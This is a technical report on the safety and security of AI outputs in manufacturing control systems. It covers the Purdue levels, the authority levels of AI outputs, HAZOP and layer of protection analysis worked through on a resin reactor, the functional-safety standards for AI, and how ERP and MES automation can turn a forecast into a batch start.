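# AI recommendations in industrial control: safety and security where business and plant systems meet in manufacturing

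## How a factory is controlled and where AI enters

Industrial control means keeping a physical process, such as a furnace, a filling line or a chemical reactor, in the state that its operators want. Sensors, computers and powered valves and motors do most of this work, often for hours without manual intervention. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. The same company also runs information technology (IT), which handles business data such as orders, planning, email and cloud services. For decades the two were largely separate. Manufacturers are now connecting them, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems send forecasts, inspection results, maintenance predictions and proposed settings between them. Many of these outputs are only displayed to planners, but some lead to physical changes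 in the plant, such as a valve moving.

### One measurement up, one order down

In a hypothetical but typical resin plant, a probe in a steam-heated vessel measures 78 °C and sends the value to a controller, the device that reads sensors and drives actuators. On a single machine, this is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short program many times a second. Large continuous plants more often use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer coordinates many local controllers. In the resin plant, the controller compares the reading with its setpoint, or target value, which here is 82 °C. The vessel is four degrees too cold, so the controller opens the steam valve a little and reads the probe again. Engineers call this circuit a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute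 of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cycle times of milliseconds to minutes for such loops. The result of one loop can also set the target of the next.

The reading of 78 also travels upward. An operator sees it on the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen staff use to watch the process and change setpoints. The historian, a database of time-stamped plant measurements, keeps it for years. The manufacturing execution system (MES), which turns orders into jobs on the plant floor, attaches the temperature record to the batch so a quality engineer can later show how the plant cooked it. Almost none of this detail reaches enterprise resource planning (ERP), the software that handles orders and stock. ERP receives a completion notice for the batch, the litres produced and the materials consumed.

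When a customer orders 4,000 litres, the ERP system finds too little in stock and creates a production order. The MES assigns the order a vessel and a time slot and selects the recipe, which includes the instruction to hold 82 °C for three hours. An operator loads the recipe into the control system, or the MES does so if the plant has automated that step. The supervisory computer sends the 82 °C setpoint to the controller, which adjusts the steam valve. If an AI output enters anywhere along this route, any automated steps that follow will act on it, so a stock forecast can affect someone standing next to the vessel.

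### Levels of a plant, and two ways of running computers

Engineers usually draw this arrangement with the Purdue model, which divides plant computing into numbered levels. Level 0 contains the field devices, such as the probe and the steam valve. Level 1 contains the controllers. Level 2 supervises one line or process area and includes its HMI screens and the upper part of a DCS. Level 3 contains site-wide systems, including the MES and the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business and enterprise networks, where ERP runs. A system's level depends more on its function than its location, so a cloud service that writes setpoints is doing supervisory work even if its server is in another country.

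Around level 3, IT practices give way to OT practices. An information security programme typically puts confidentiality first, whereas NIST ranks the needs of an OT environment as safety, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. A control loop may not tolerate the message delays that an office system can. Restarting, the usual fix for an office computer, can ruin a batch if the computer is a controller.

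Patching is slower for the same reason. Both the vendor and the plant must test an update thoroughly, engineers schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and some equipment runs operating systems that vendors no longer support. According to NIST, typical IT components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some systems lasting more than 20. An AI supplier that revises its model every month may therefore be sending recommendations to a controller that is more than ten years old.

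### What convergence means, and how far it has gone

Convergence is the industry's term for joining IT and OT. It covers several changes that often happen separately. Controllers move from proprietary wiring to the Ethernet and internet protocols that offices use. Historian data goes to a cloud service for analysis. A machine builder's technician logs in from abroad to diagnose a fault, which saves a flight and perhaps two days of lost production. Companies combine production, maintenance and sales data on one platform, so a planner can check the state of a batch without phoning the control room. According to NIST, these changes leave industrial systems significantly less isolated from the outside world than older systems were.

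The motives for adding AI are mostly commercial. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Manufacturing* (2026) is based on a survey of over 350 decision-makers in 19 countries, of whom 63% gave productivity as a main reason for their interest and 48% gave cost. IT and OT teams must connect the business and plant systems, but 43% of the organisations reported little or no collaboration between the two teams, up from 41% in 2024.

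Estimates of how many manufacturers use AI vary widely, mainly because surveyors ask different people. The soundest figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a nationally representative survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Digit Software, which sells ERP systems, extracted the manufacturing results, and the trade site Automation.com published them as *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). In February 2026, 13.9% of manufacturers reported using AI, and the average among large ones was 28.8%. For all industries, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the national figure at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large companies are more likely to adopt AI. If firms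 follow their stated plans, the 18% would rise to 22% within six months.

The share of manufacturers with AI near the production line is likely to be well under 13.9%, because the Bureau asks about AI in any business function. A factory whose marketing office drafts leaflets with a chatbot counts as a user. In the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, AI is less common in production and supply chain than in sales and marketing. The growth rate is also unreliable. Digit starts from 1.8% in September 2023, when the Bureau's question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. The Bureau widened the question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

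Cisco reports a far higher figure, with 59% of the manufacturers it surveyed actively deploying AI at scale. But Cisco sells industrial networks, it surveyed only firms with revenue above $100 million, and nearly a quarter of its sample runs warehouses. The survey is more useful for showing what large firms are attempting. Of those surveyed, 63% were exploring or deploying AI for supply chains and logistics, 54% for automated quality inspection and 46% for predictive maintenance. Adoption also varies by industry. In the European Union, the OECD finds it "modest and highly fragmented", with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead of food, textiles and basic metals.

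### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries released *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing. They worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security vendors contributed.

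The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it overrides no existing legal duty. They address it to owners of critical infrastructure, which includes only part of manufacturing. It still matters because little similar guidance exists; the agencies say current international AI standards broadly assume an IT setting. The agencies organise their advice under four principles.

1. Understand AI: know how it can fail in a plant, train the people who will rely on it, and verify that its makers designed it securely.
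2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: ask whether an established tool would do the job, and settle what the vendor may do with plant data before connecting anything.
3. Establish governance and assurance: decide who answers for the system, bring it under existing security procedures, and test it away from production first.
4. Embed oversight and failsafes: keep people able to intervene, log inputs and outputs, and make sure that the plant can carry on when the AI fails.

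The fourth principle is titled "safety and security practices" in the document's introduction and "oversight and failsafe practices" in its own chapter heading, but the advice is the same.

### Kinds of AI and where they sit

CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the relay-style programs that have run PLCs for decades. Their advice focuses on machine learning, language models and agents, which raise harder safety and security questions. For a factory, it helps to treat optimisers as a separate kind of AI.

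A predictive machine-learning model derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new data. For example, a model trained on vibration records from pumps that later failed can estimate the chance that a particular pump will fail within 30 days. The output is a number or a category, which engineers can later compare with what happened.

An optimiser searches for the settings or schedule that score best on an objective, such as energy per tonne, within stated limits. It needs a model of the process, built from physical equations, learned patterns or both. Because it selects whatever the model scores highest, it tends to choose options for which the model predicts better results than the plant would deliver.

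Large language models generate text in response to a prompt. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Agents choose a sequence of steps, often using a language model, and carry it out through other software.

| Kind of AI | Usual Purdue levels | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive machine learning | 0–3 | Estimating bearing wear from historian data |
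| Optimiser | 2–3 for process settings, 4 for schedules and stock | Proposing a dryer temperature that uses less gas |
| Language model | 4–5, on data exported from the plant | Summarising a month of maintenance notes |
| Agent | 4–5 | Drafting a purchase order for a spare part |

The placements of machine learning, language models and agents follow the joint guidance and describe typical use, though others are possible. Some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models at level 1, for instance to detect anomalies. The agencies also warn that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A maintenance team that replaces a worn-out device like for like could therefore install AI without intending to.

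### Three levels of authority

The kind of AI does not settle how much it may do. That depends on its authority level, of which this report uses three.

An advisory system informs a person and has no path to the equipment. An example is a maintenance model that lists the pumps most likely to fail for a planner to consider. A supervised system proposes a specific action and waits for human approval. An optimiser might propose raising a dryer's setpoint from 80 °C to 83 °C, and the controller would receive the new value only after the operator accepted it on the HMI. A constrained autonomous system acts within fixed limits without waiting for approval. The same optimiser could change the dryer's setpoint every ten minutes, by no more than half a degree at a time and only between 78 °C and 84 °C, while a check outside the AI system rejects anything beyond those limits.

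The two dryer examples can use exactly the same model. Its authority depends on how its output is connected to the plant. An inspection camera wired to a reject arm acts without human approval, whatever the project documents call it.

The joint guidance distinguishes more coarsely between passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing change management process, and active AI, which directly influences control. The agencies warn that with active systems, problems can escalate before operators notice them. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence* (Raveling, 2026) advises plants to begin with advisory uses, which are easier to validate than automatic setpoint changes.

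There is a good engineering reason for that order. A model can show that two things move together, but Control Global's *Reality check* points out that a control engineer must judge whether one causes the other, whether the link will last and whether anyone can safely act on it. Suppose a model finds that batches of resin turn out badly when the steam valve has been wide open, and the valve was open because the raw material arrived cold. An engineer given this finding as advice might trace the problem to an unheated storage tank, but an automatic system that closed the valve would make the next cold batch worse.

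### Safety, security and one wrong number

"Safety" in this field usually means functional safety, the part of protection from physical harm that depends on control and protective equipment working correctly. Cybersecurity means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Safety and cybersecurity tend to be the responsibility of separate departments, whose standards and training differ.

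The same wrong value can result from a safety problem or a security problem. Suppose an AI system recommends 92 °C for a resin vessel that should be at 82 °C. The vessel overheats in the same way whatever caused the error. Residue on the temperature probe may have made it read ten degrees low, leading the model to compensate. The plant may have switched in the spring to a raw material that the model has never seen. Or an intruder could have used a stolen remote-support password to alter the historian data that the model reads.

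Each cause needs a different remedy. Calibration and a second probe deal with the coated sensor, and retesting after a change of material deals with the outdated model. Neither stops an intruder, so the plant also needs access control and logs that show who altered what. A second probe can reveal an error caused by residue on the first, but an intruder may falsify both readings and the operator's screen. NIST lists false information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes among the incidents that an OT system may face. A safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that cuts the steam at a fixed limit, would stop the overheating whatever its cause, provided that the fault or the intruder cannot affect it as well.

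## Tracing what an AI output can move and analysing the hazards

To judge whether a plant is protected against a wrong AI value, engineers have to know where the value goes. Project documents are a poor guide because they describe the system as its buyers intended it, and other teams often connect more software later. It is safer to follow the output until it reaches either a person who makes a real decision or a device that moves something.

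### Six questions for each output

The team should trace each output separately, because one AI system may have several. An optimiser might send a setpoint, a confidence score and a "no recommendation" code, each to a different destination. The team answers six questions about each output.

1. What is the output? Record its units, its range and how often the system produces it.
2. What consumes it? List every screen, database and program that reads it, and then whatever reads those. Interface settings are better evidence than a network drawing.
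3. What happens if nobody intervenes? Look for timers, default approvals and overnight jobs.
4. How much time is there to stop it? Start from the moment the output leaves the AI system, end when nobody can prevent the harm any longer, and subtract the time a person needs to notice, decide and act.
5. Is the effect reversible? An operator can return a setpoint to 82 °C in seconds, but a batch that has set solid in the vessel is lost.
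6. What is the worst physical result? Assume that every safeguard fails. A later step gives credit for safeguards, and a team that allows for them here will count them twice.

For a hypothetical resin plant, part of the finished list might look like this.

| Output | Consumer | If nobody intervenes | Time to stop it | Reversible? | Worst physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure risk | Planner's screen | Nothing moves | Days | Yes | None directly, unless planners stop inspecting pumps with low scores |
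| Vessel temperature setpoint | Controller | The steam valve moves within seconds | About 10 minutes | Setpoint yes, batch often not | Runaway reaction and burst vessel |
| Estimated viscosity | MES batch record | The MES ends the cook and opens the transfer valve | Under a minute | No | Half-reacted resin overheats in an uncooled tank |

Judged by the third column, the viscosity estimate is acting alone.

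### How an advisory estimate comes to open a valve

The viscosity estimate could have come to control the valve to the storage tank through small, reasonable steps. For years, a technician took a sample every half hour, measured its viscosity in the laboratory and typed the figure into the batch record. When the figure reached the target, the MES ended the cook and opened the valve. The plant then bought a model that estimates viscosity from the vessel temperature and the torque on the stirrer. The vendor accurately described the model as advisory, because it only plotted a line on a screen.

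Later, to save typing, an IT developer had the estimate copied automatically into the field the technician used to fill in. Nobody changed the model, the MES rule or the controller. But the process no longer included the technician, who had sometimes distrusted a figure and taken a second sample.

If a stirrer bearing starts to stick, the torque rises and the model estimates that the resin is thicker than it is. The MES then transfers the batch an hour early into a tank with no cooling, where it keeps reacting. This can happen without an intruder and with every program working as its developers intended. *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) makes a similar point about security: corrupted historian data or a compromised supplier update can do harm while the controller remains untouched.

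The plant could remove the link, or make the technician confirm the figure before the transfer. It could also keep the automation if it analyses the estimate as a control action with its own limits and safeguards. Whichever it chooses, someone has to repeat the trace when a new program starts reading an AI output. In many companies, an IT team can add such a program without telling a control engineer.

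### Applying HAZOP guidewords

For outputs that can hurt someone, the next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The process industries have used this method since the 1970s, and the standard IEC 61882 describes it. A team that knows the plant examines one part of the process, called a node, at a time. They pick an attribute, such as temperature, and combine it with guidewords such as "no", "more" or "early". For "more temperature", they work out what could overheat a vessel, what would follow and what would prevent it.

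HAZOP suits AI better than methods that start from component failures. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that HAZOP considers deviations in the main process parameters rather than failure modes. A team can therefore list the ways one output number can be wrong without having to list every way a neural network might go wrong internally, which is impossible. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems with learned components, treating operational functions as nodes and including the data that flows between them.

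Six guidewords cover most of what can happen to an AI output. Here they are for the resin vessel, whose setpoint should be 82 °C.

| Guideword | Example | Possible consequence | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 92 °C | The reaction speeds up and pressure rises | An upper limit |
| Too low | 70 °C | Unreacted material builds up, then reacts all at once when the vessel warms | A lower limit |
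| Late | A correct reduction arrives ten minutes after the reaction began to heat itself | Cooling starts too late | A deadline for each value |
| Stale | The 06:00 value is still arriving at 09:00 because a data link has frozen | The controller holds a target for a stage that has ended | The age of the input data |
| Missing | No value arrives | The controller keeps the last setpoint or goes to a default | A timeout alarm |
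| Plausible but wrong | 84 °C, correct for another grade of resin | The wrong reaction proceeds within normal limits | The recipe or a laboratory sample |

A team in a hurry may skip "too low" for a heating setpoint because it looks harmless. Team members often disagree about "missing", because the data scientist assumes that the controller will hold its last value and the control engineer has configured something else. "Plausible but wrong" takes the most work. A range check cannot catch it, so the team has to find independent information to check the output against, and for some outputs none exists.

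*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* also warns that the number of combinations explodes when analysts consider too many deviations, and that the result depends heavily on the analyst and the team. It therefore makes sense to reserve full sessions for outputs that could cause injury or lasting damage. HAZOP also tends to examine one deviation at a time, so it can miss problems that arise from interactions between parts that all work correctly, as in the viscosity example. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers further techniques necessary, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions across a whole system.

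For each deviation, the team should also ask whether someone could cause it on purpose. An intruder can raise a setpoint and falsify the temperature reading in the same minute, a combination that most HAZOP teams would dismiss as too unlikely a coincidence. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system since its 2016 edition.

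### Protection layers and the safety instrumented system

After a HAZOP produces a list of accident scenarios, the team must decide whether the existing safeguards are enough for each one. A reactor usually has several safeguards. The ordinary control system, which safety engineers call the basic process control system (BPCS), keeps the temperature near its setpoint. If that fails, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the temperature keeps rising, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the heat, and if pressure still builds, a relief valve opens. Each of these can count as a protection layer if it can stop the accident without help from the others.

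Two standards govern the SIS. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. The current version of IEC 61511's main part is the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). Builders of individual machines mostly use related standards, such as ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

The SIS performs safety functions, such as closing the steam valve if the vessel exceeds 95 °C. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliable it must be. IEC 61508 has two SIL scales, and which one applies depends on how often the function has to act.

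| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

In HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, low demand means no more than once a year. The chance of failure then depends on testing, because a stuck valve can go unnoticed until someone tries to close it. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation:

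average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failures per year × test interval in years ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because a fault can arise at any point between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. With 0.02 such failures a year and an annual test, the result is 0.01.

### Limits on credit for ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits how much a safety analysis may rely on the ordinary control system. When a control failure starts the accident, the team may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. That is about one in 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the US committee on these standards, says engineers complain about this rule more than any other. He agrees that it is pessimistic about hardware but defends it, partly because people can change a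 control loop, or switch it to manual, without the formal review that an SIS would require. The figure is also the threshold for SIL 1 in continuous operation, so anyone who claims a lower rate has to design the control system as a safety controller.

When ordinary control is one of the safeguards, it can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Kenexis adds, in its commentary on a later clause, that an analysis may count at most two control-system items in any one scenario, and that a standby copy of a DCS controller does not count as an independent second item.

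The same limits should apply to an optimiser that writes setpoints through the control system. Suppose its vendor claims that one setpoint in ten million is harmful. At one setpoint every 15 minutes, that would be 0.0035 harmful setpoints a year, but the team still has to enter about 0.1 a year unless the vendor has built the whole function to a SIL. If a second AI model on the same control system monitors the first, the team can claim a risk reduction factor of ten at most, and no reduction if both models use the same faulty data.

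The arithmetic also depends on the layers being independent, which *Cyber LOPA* (2020) defines as the failure of one layer not changing the likelihood of another's failure. HSE's guidance extends the check to shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance staff. Chambers adds that a layer must be effective by itself, which includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it, and that the plant must have records to prove this. HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display. Chambers' example is the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which exploded in 2005. Operators there had both controlled tank filling and provided the protection against overfilling. Afterwards the industry added a final electromechanical layer.

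### An illustrative layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) turns these rules into a calculation. The team estimates how often something happens that could start the accident, multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent layer fails, and compares the result with a target. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real plant.

An optimiser writes a temperature setpoint to a reactor every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year. One in 100,000 of those setpoints is harmful, meaning it would burst the reactor if nothing stopped it. That gives about 0.35 harmful setpoints a year, or about one every three years.

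| Layer | Chance of failing | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.35 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| SIS | 0.01 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

HSE's guidance gives 0.1 as the typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system. The reactor meets the company's target of 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year by a factor of nearly three.

Then an engineer notices that the alarm and the optimiser use the same temperature probe. If residue makes the probe read low, the optimiser asks for more heat and the alarm stays silent. The alarm fails in exactly the situation it was meant for, so it loses its credit:

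0.35 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

This is three and a half times the target, although no equipment has changed. If the SIS used that probe too, only the relief valve would be left to protect the reactor, which would then burst about once in 290 years (3.5 × 10⁻³ per year).

The team could refine the estimate by giving each cause its own row. If they can show that the probe accounts for only a fifth of the harmful setpoints, those 0.07 events a year get no credit for the alarm and contribute 7 × 10⁻⁶. The other 0.28 keep that credit and contribute 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The total of 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ just meets the target, but a second probe for the alarm is a better solution because few teams could justify the one-fifth estimate precisely enough to rely on so thin a margin.

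The rate of 1 harmful setpoint in 100,000 is the least well-supported number in the calculation. To support it with 95% confidence, the plant would need about 300,000 setpoints in a row without a harmful one, which would take more than eight years. Meeting the target without the alarm would require a rate of about 1 in 350,000 and about 30 years of evidence. These figures also assume that errors occur independently, but a coated probe spoils every setpoint until someone cleans it. Teams may therefore do better to estimate how often each underlying fault occurs in a year. They can also put a request gate, a fixed check outside the AI system, in front of the controller to reject the worst values, though a gate inside the ordinary control system is subject to the same ceiling of ten.

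The risk target is also a choice. Kenexis notes that the United States sets no numerical limit and leaves the judgement to operating companies. Some use a target of 10⁻⁶ a year for a death on site, which the reactor does not meet even with a working alarm.

Without the relief valve, instruments would have to provide the entire 35,000-fold reduction needed to bring 0.35 events a year down to 10⁻⁵. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* explains that IEC 61511 imposes extra duties when instruments alone must provide a reduction of 10,000-fold or more. The company must first reconsider a safer process or a safeguard without instruments, and look again for common causes of failure. If it still relies on instruments alone, it must calculate how far their failures depend on each other.

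### More frequent demands on the SIS

Suppose someone shortens the optimiser's interval from 15 minutes to one minute to follow the process more closely. The model and its error rate of 1 in 100,000 stay the same, but the optimiser now writes 525,600 setpoints a year, of which about 5.3 are harmful. If the alarm shares the faulty probe, all of these reach the SIS, which then faces a demand about every ten weeks, although engineers designed it for less than one a year.

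The figure of 0.01 is then no longer valid, because it assumed that an annual test would usually reveal a stuck valve before the plant needed it. With a demand every ten weeks, the next harmful setpoint will probably arrive before a test reveals the fault. Accidents then get past the SIS about as often as the SIS fails, which in this example is 0.02 times a year. Even with the relief valve, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 20 times the target. This is why IEC 61508 uses failures per hour for high-demand systems. The voting draft of its next edition, CENELEC/IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps separate scales for low-demand and high-demand systems.

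Real errors occur in succession, as the coated probe shows, so the true rise in demands might be smaller than fifteenfold. The change still needs a safety review, even though it may be only a line in a settings file that nobody thinks of as part of the safety system. HSE expects designers to have considered any failure of ordinary control equipment that can raise the demand rate on a safety system.

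An optimiser can also weaken the design through setpoints that all look acceptable. Running close to a limit is often more profitable. If the optimiser gradually moves normal operation from 82 °C to 90 °C, and the SIS trips at 95 °C, the margin shrinks from 13 degrees to five. The operator has less time to respond to the alarm, and small disturbances that used to die away now cause a trip. HSE lists adequate margins between normal and safe limits among the conditions on which a safety system's performance depends. The SIS design documents should therefore include the optimiser's permitted range, and anyone who widens it should have to revisit the LOPA.

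### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 were developed for hardware and conventionally written software. The main attempt to relate them to AI is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI systems by how close they come to a safety function and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

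| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A camera model that stops a robot when a person approaches |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses a worn shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
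| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The reactor optimiser |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An energy report on a separate computer |

TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. Many process optimisers must therefore belong in level C, including some that their suppliers consider unrelated to safety.

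The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical Indian edition, gives the technology classes in full. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters they set by hand. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods give enough assurance. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code that runs a neural network may be class I while the trained network is class II or III.

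At level D, existing safety methods are enough whatever the class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At levels A to C, the scheme allows only AI that has finished learning before use, and it has no accepted route for class III. A reactor optimiser that retrains itself every night and changes the demand on the SIS therefore falls outside the scheme. Its owner could either freeze the model and find enough evidence for class II, or confine the optimiser so tightly that it can no longer affect the SIS, which would make it level D.

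In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, the German commission on occupational safety standards, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised a draft of the scheme. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the application is. A level C model gets the same letter on a bottle labeller as on a reactor. They also found it circular to define the classes by compliance with existing standards, since the document was written because those standards fail to deal with AI. Both features remain in the published version. The letters help in deciding what kind of evidence to collect, but the LOPA still has to establish how much risk reduction the plant needs.

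### The standards still in draft

A joint group from the international AI and functional safety committees is writing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, states that engineers should use it with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3, which has the same title as TR 5469 and gives application examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

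The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope that BSI published covers class I algorithms directly, and class II algorithms in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, manufacturers with class II systems will have a standard that depends on an unfinished specification. A supplier who advertises "TS 22440 compliance" in December 2026 can only mean compliance with a draft, and the buyer should ask which draft.

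### Whether to put AI inside a safety function

The best argument for doing so is that conventional instruments cannot detect some dangers. A temperature switch cannot recognise a person's arm behind a pallet or a thin jet of vapour in a camera image. In those cases the realistic alternative to AI may be a guard that workers keep removing, or no protection at all. AI can also anticipate a hazard, whereas a conventional trip acts only once a limit is reached.

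The argument against using AI in safety-related systems is mainly about evidence. Khlaaf explains that engineers establish the safety of hardware by measuring random failures, but for ordinary software they apply more rigorous development techniques as the SIL rises. Those techniques rely on a specification to check the software against, and a model that learns its behaviour from examples has no complete specification. TR 5469 notes that some existing standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems.

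Testing cannot easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails no more than once in 100 demands, an engineer needs about 300 demands without a failure, but a low-demand function has fewer than one demand a year. Records from other plants would help, but *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes real process-failure data as not readily available, and sparse where they exist. That leaves simulated failures, and the reliability of those results depends on how accurate the simulator is.

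The same paper describes a possible way around part of the problem. It presents a system that learns logical rules instead of the numerical weights of a neural network, and reports a feasibility test on the production of ethylene oxide. Although this doesn't produce the missing failure data, an engineer can read a rule, check and challenge it, and perhaps program it into a conventional safety controller.

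In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because they can invent plausible false information. The question is less settled for other learned models, especially for cameras around machines. In a process plant with a conventional SIS available, the evidence favours keeping the learned model outside the safety function and giving it no credit in the LOPA. The model can still be useful in that role. For example, the plant might let it request an earlier shutdown but never delay or cancel one. This would cause some false trips, each followed by a restart.

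In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe a design of this kind for refuelling ships. A conventional emergency shutdown acts when hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn. A separate AI system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can respond sooner. The AI forecast takes seconds, whereas a full physical simulation would take hours. On experimental data from a test channel, the average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. Flehmig and colleagues had no open data from a real ship's compartment.

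They class the AI system as level D because the shutdown works without it. But the system is meant to help operators avoid shutdowns. That would lower the demand rate on the safety system, which is TR 5469's own example of level C. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same hydrogen sensors in this design. If those sensors read low, the operators will get a reassuring forecast and the shutdown will come late.

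## Checking supply chain and scheduling outputs before they release work

A wrong demand forecast may take weeks to have any physical effect, whereas a wrong setpoint reaches a steam valve within seconds. The forecast first passes through purchasing, stock and scheduling software that a control engineer may never open. The delay gives people time to catch the error if someone checks the plan before software turns it into a delivery or a batch.

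### From forecast to batch start

Suppose a model at the resin plant raises its July forecast for one grade. The steps below are typical of plants that use business and batch software from the large vendors.

1. Planning software in the ERP system compares the forecast with stock and existing orders. It then writes planned orders, which are proposals to buy, move or make something. This usually happens overnight without approval, and nothing physical changes yet.
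2. The software turns planned orders into real ones, which planners call firming. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, from the manual for its Dynamics 365 supply chain software, describes an automatic mode that firms any order whose date falls within a set number of days. Another mode firms every order that matches a filter, and Microsoft warns that uncritical use can create "massive numbers of unwanted" orders.
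3. The supplier ships the material. The stock plan already counts it as available from its due date, so the schedule may depend on something that is still on a lorry.
4. The scheduler assigns a vessel and a time, and someone releases the production order. SAP's *Production Planning and Operations Agent*, a product page from the German business software company, describes an agent that checks materials, capacity and scheduling. It suggests alternative components if something is short, and releases the order once a planner approves.
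5. On release, SAP's software automatically builds control recipes, the instructions for making the batch. According to SAP's *Process Management (PP-PI-PMA)*, these go either to an operator or to the process control system. SAP's *Control Recipe Download* adds that a new recipe can itself trigger the job that sends it.
6. The batch starts. Siemens offers a script interface through which a program can create, release and start batches, and ABB sells software that downloads the parameters and starts the recipe. In Sepasoft's *Controlling Batch Runs*, a manual for similar software, the automatic mode runs straight through, while the semi-automatic mode waits for an operator before each transition.

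Software can therefore continue unprompted at steps 1, 2, 5 and 6. If a plant has switched on all of these settings, the planner at step 4, who is looking at availability and dates, may be the last person to make a decision before the vessel heats up. Tracing each output, as the previous section described, shows which settings are on.

Vendors are also automating more of the decisions in between. SAP (2026) announced more than 60 supply chain agents that act "within defined business guardrails", while people set the goals. A business guardrail such as a spending limit does not prevent a tank from being overfilled.

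### How a plan becomes a physical hazard

Planning software works with costs, dates and quantities. It can create a hazard when one of those numbers stands for something physical that the software does not represent.

For example, when one solvent runs short, a scheduler may substitute another with the same purity and a similar price. If the substitute ignites at a lower temperature, a vessel that was safe with the original solvent may no longer be safe, even though every field in the order is valid.

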